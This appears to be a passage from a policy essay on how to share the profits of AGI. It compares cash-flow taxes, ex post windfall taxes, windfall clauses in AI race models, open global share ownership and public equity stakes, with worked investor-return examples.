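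Governments may not want to pay for 60 percent of every failed start-up. In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a version of the tax for mines and oil fields in which the state pays nothing at the start. The investor's costs go into an account that grows each year at a threshold rate, and the investor pays tax only on receipts above the balance. Australia has taxed offshore oil in a similar way since the 1980s.

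With a 15 percent threshold, the $10 million account would reach $40.5 million after ten years. An investor who received $50 million would pay 60 percent of the $9.5 million above that amount and keep $44.3 million, or 4.4x. An investor who received $600 billion would keep about $240 billion, or 24,000x. This version reduces the highest multiples but does not cap them.

It is also less neutral, because an investor whose only company fails gets no refund. The start-up with a 5 percent chance of success would have to return about 196x before tax, instead of 81x, to be worth backing. A fund that backed twenty such companies could avoid most of this problem if the law let it set its nineteen failures against its one success. The combined account would grow to 81 times the stake in one company, which equals the winner's return, so the fund would owe no tax.

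Even Brown's version has weaknesses. It refunds money but not effort, so a founder who worked for years on a low salary would lose 60 percent of the reward and get nothing back for the work. And although it doesn't affect whether a project is worth doing, a company with a rare chance of building AGI would rather do so in a country that let it keep everything.

The refunds would be hard to defend politically. A 60 percent refund on OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.9 billion would have been about $12.5 billion, and voters could reasonably object to the government sending that money to an AI company. The same rule would bring in $7.2 trillion in any year the company made $12 trillion, but investors and voters would both have to believe that the rule would last.

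### Limits announced after success

A government could instead wait until a company has built AGI and then take most of the profits, without having to pay for any failures. But if investors expect this, they will ask for better terms when they first invest.

If the investors who need 81x think there is a 50 percent chance that a government will take 60 percent of any large gain, they would expect to keep 70 percent on average and would need about 116x. A 100x cap written into their contract would still have allowed them the 81x they needed. A firm limit agreed beforehand can therefore take far more of an AGI windfall than an uncertain threat of government claims, while discouraging investors less.

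Supporters of a later tax can reply that if nobody foresaw the gains, taxing them changes no past decision. Someone who invested $10 million hoping for 100x would have done so even if a government were later going to take everything above 1,000x. Britain did something like this in 1997, after investors had already bought shares in its privatised utilities. It charged the companies a one-off tax of about £5 billion on the grounds that the previous government had sold them too cheaply.

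Future investors can learn from the experience, however. If a government took everything above a 1,000x return from the people who funded AGI, people considering funding a fusion reactor might expect the same treatment. Limiting the tax to unforeseen gains would do little to reassure them, since officials would decide afterwards what investors had foreseen. And investors in a company that openly aimed to build AGI could say they had foreseen a windfall all along.

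How much this matters depends on where the tax starts. A tax on companies that earn more than 1 percent of world output would deter few fusion investors, because they can get the return they need from a much smaller success. A tax that started at a 10x return would deter many of them.

Governments also gain information by waiting. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that replacing a later tax with an early promise means fixing the terms before anyone knows what the economy will look like. A rate that seems generous in 2026 might be far too low if AGI put most people out of work. A government could solve part of this problem by announcing a formula now that raises the rate as a company's share of world output grows. Existing shareholders could still complain, but new investors would know the terms before they bought.

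### Sharing the prize in a race

Companies racing to build AGI may neglect safety because the winner gets so much more than the losers. Sharing the prize could make them more careful, and two mathematical models show how.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, start from an earlier model of a race between companies of different ability. Each company chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the fastest wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If the companies know one another's abilities, the leader chooses

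safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage over its closest rival, and e measures how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with a disaster. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, a company doesn't mind losing at all.

A windfall clause lowers e, because a company that loses misses out on less. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner has promised to give away, and let d be how bad the companies consider that donation, on the same scale as e. Then e becomes

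e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

Suppose Δ is 0.2, e is 0.5 and d is 0.3. The last column shows the leader's expected payoff as a fraction of what it would get by winning safely and keeping everything.

| Share promised | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 18% | 46% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 |

The leader doubles its own expected payoff by promising 68 percent of the prize, since a prize is worth little if the race will probably end in disaster. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because more companies are competing. They also find that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, though the leader might want to weaken it.

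In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company is bound before the others. This would be hard to arrange, particularly between American and Chinese companies. The model also has a single winner, and the clause works only if the companies put some value on the donations. The promises must also be large. In the example, giving away 18 percent improves the chance of avoiding disaster by only 6 percentage points. O'Keefe and colleagues' rates would take roughly that share from a company earning a tenth of world output.

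In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a starker result with two rivals, which could be countries. Suppose AGI is worth $50 trillion, costs $1 trillion to deploy and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, while a disaster would cost each side $500 trillion. The side that goes first would lose $6 trillion on average, but the side that lets its rival go first would lose $50 trillion on average, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the gain. So both rush to deploy, and a bigger disaster wouldn't stop them, since it would hurt the leader and the follower equally.

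If the two sides agree to split the prize equally, the leader expects to lose $28.5 trillion and the follower $27.5 trillion, so neither side gains by going first any more. Tan also calculates the smallest share for the follower that would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two sides combined. That share is 49.5 percent in this example, and it would be 33 percent if a disaster cost each side only $10 trillion.

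Tan calls this a windfall clause, but the money goes to the rival, not to the public. If the winner instead gave half the prize to charity and the rival got nothing from it, the leader would still expect to lose $28.5 trillion, but the follower would expect to lose the full $50 trillion, and both would keep racing. Donations would help only to the extent that the rival cared where they went. The clause works for the same reason in Bova and colleagues' analysis.

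Tan also assumes that if one side waits, its rival will deploy. If both could trust each other to hold off, each would lose nothing, which is better than any of these outcomes. Tan contrasts this with a RAND study of the choice before a race begins. That study found that cooperation can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

The models give good reason to think sharing could make a race safer, but they are not evidence that it would. They also leave out investors, who would have to fund companies that had promised away half the prize or more.

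### Shares for anyone who can pay

Rivals could also share the gains from AGI by owning stock in each other's companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that AGI companies sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including governments that the host country considers rivals. He thinks this might make foreign powers slightly less eager to race, though not enough at present to make them give up their own projects.

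Bostrom's proposal does not limit investors' returns. In its full form, it would also protect those returns, because the host government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. Bostrom worries that an AGI company with a huge windfall, few employees and the blame for mass unemployment would be a tempting target for such measures. If many powerful people owned shares, they would have a reason to defend the company. Ordinary taxes would continue, and Bostrom counts on them to spread some of the gains.

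Bostrom argues that ownership by shareholders around the world would be less unequal than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Global share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would have one of about 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8 percent of humanity.

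This is a fair point against nationalisation by one country, but 0.90 is still extremely unequal. The girl in the village has no money to buy shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy them for people like her, and that in the most extreme outcomes even slight generosity would be enough. If someone who owned 1,000 galaxies gave away one, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. That would meet most material needs, but everyone would be depending on one owner's goodwill.

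A right to buy shares is also worth little if their price already reflects the chance of AGI. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", and Anthropic's public offering brought the world closer to that model. But the offering gave ordinary buyers hardly any say over the company, and a say is one of the main things Bostrom wanted foreign investors to have.

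### Governments as shareholders

A government could own shares on behalf of people who can't afford them. In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). He argued that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, though Anthropic was not taking part. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, was also interested in public stakes.

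The proposals differ greatly in size. Altman floated the idea of each leading AI company giving 5 percent of its equity to an American fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Sanders proposed 50 percent, which would create a $7 trillion fund, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). That implies the companies are together worth about $14 trillion, so the plan presumably covers far more than OpenAI and Anthropic.

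If one company earned $12 trillion a year and paid it all out, a 5 percent stake would bring in $600 billion, or about $1,800 for each American. A 50 percent stake would bring in about $18,000 each.

How much a stake costs investors depends on whether the government pays for it. If it buys new shares at a fair price, it does roughly what Brown's tax would do, and other investors' returns don't change. If it takes shares for nothing, everyone else owns less of the company. The table compares these arrangements for the investor who put in $10 million, assuming each was in place from the start and did not affect the company's performance.

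| Arrangement | Ordinary success | Profits equal a tenth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares, including open global investment | 5x | 60,000x |
| Windfall clause | 5x | 49,000x |
| 60% cash-flow tax with refunds | 5x | 60,000x, on $4 million |
| 60% tax on returns above 15% a year | 4.4x | 24,000x |
| 5% public stake, free | 4.8x | 57,000x |
| 50% public stake, free | 2.5x | 30,000x |
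| 100x return cap | 5x | 100x |

A free 50 percent government stake would cut the investor's return from an ordinary success to less than 10 percent a year, below what the investor required, but would still leave a 30,000x return from AGI. If investors expected the government to take half of every promising company, they would back fewer of them. A free 5 percent stake would do little harm, but it would take only a twentieth of the windfall.

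Supporters want more from public ownership than money. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Voting shares could also give a government influence over a company, which a tax would not. But the government would then profit from a company that it might need to stop. A government that owned half of a $1.25 trillion company would lose more than $300 billion if delaying a dangerous model halved the share price.

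Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, the public could share their losses as well as their gains. Sanders points to the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents, but Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Norway puts its oil money into thousands of foreign companies, so its savings don't depend on the oil industry alone. A fund that held only AI shares would be worth least if the AI boom collapsed, when the government might also have to help people who had lost their jobs and savings.
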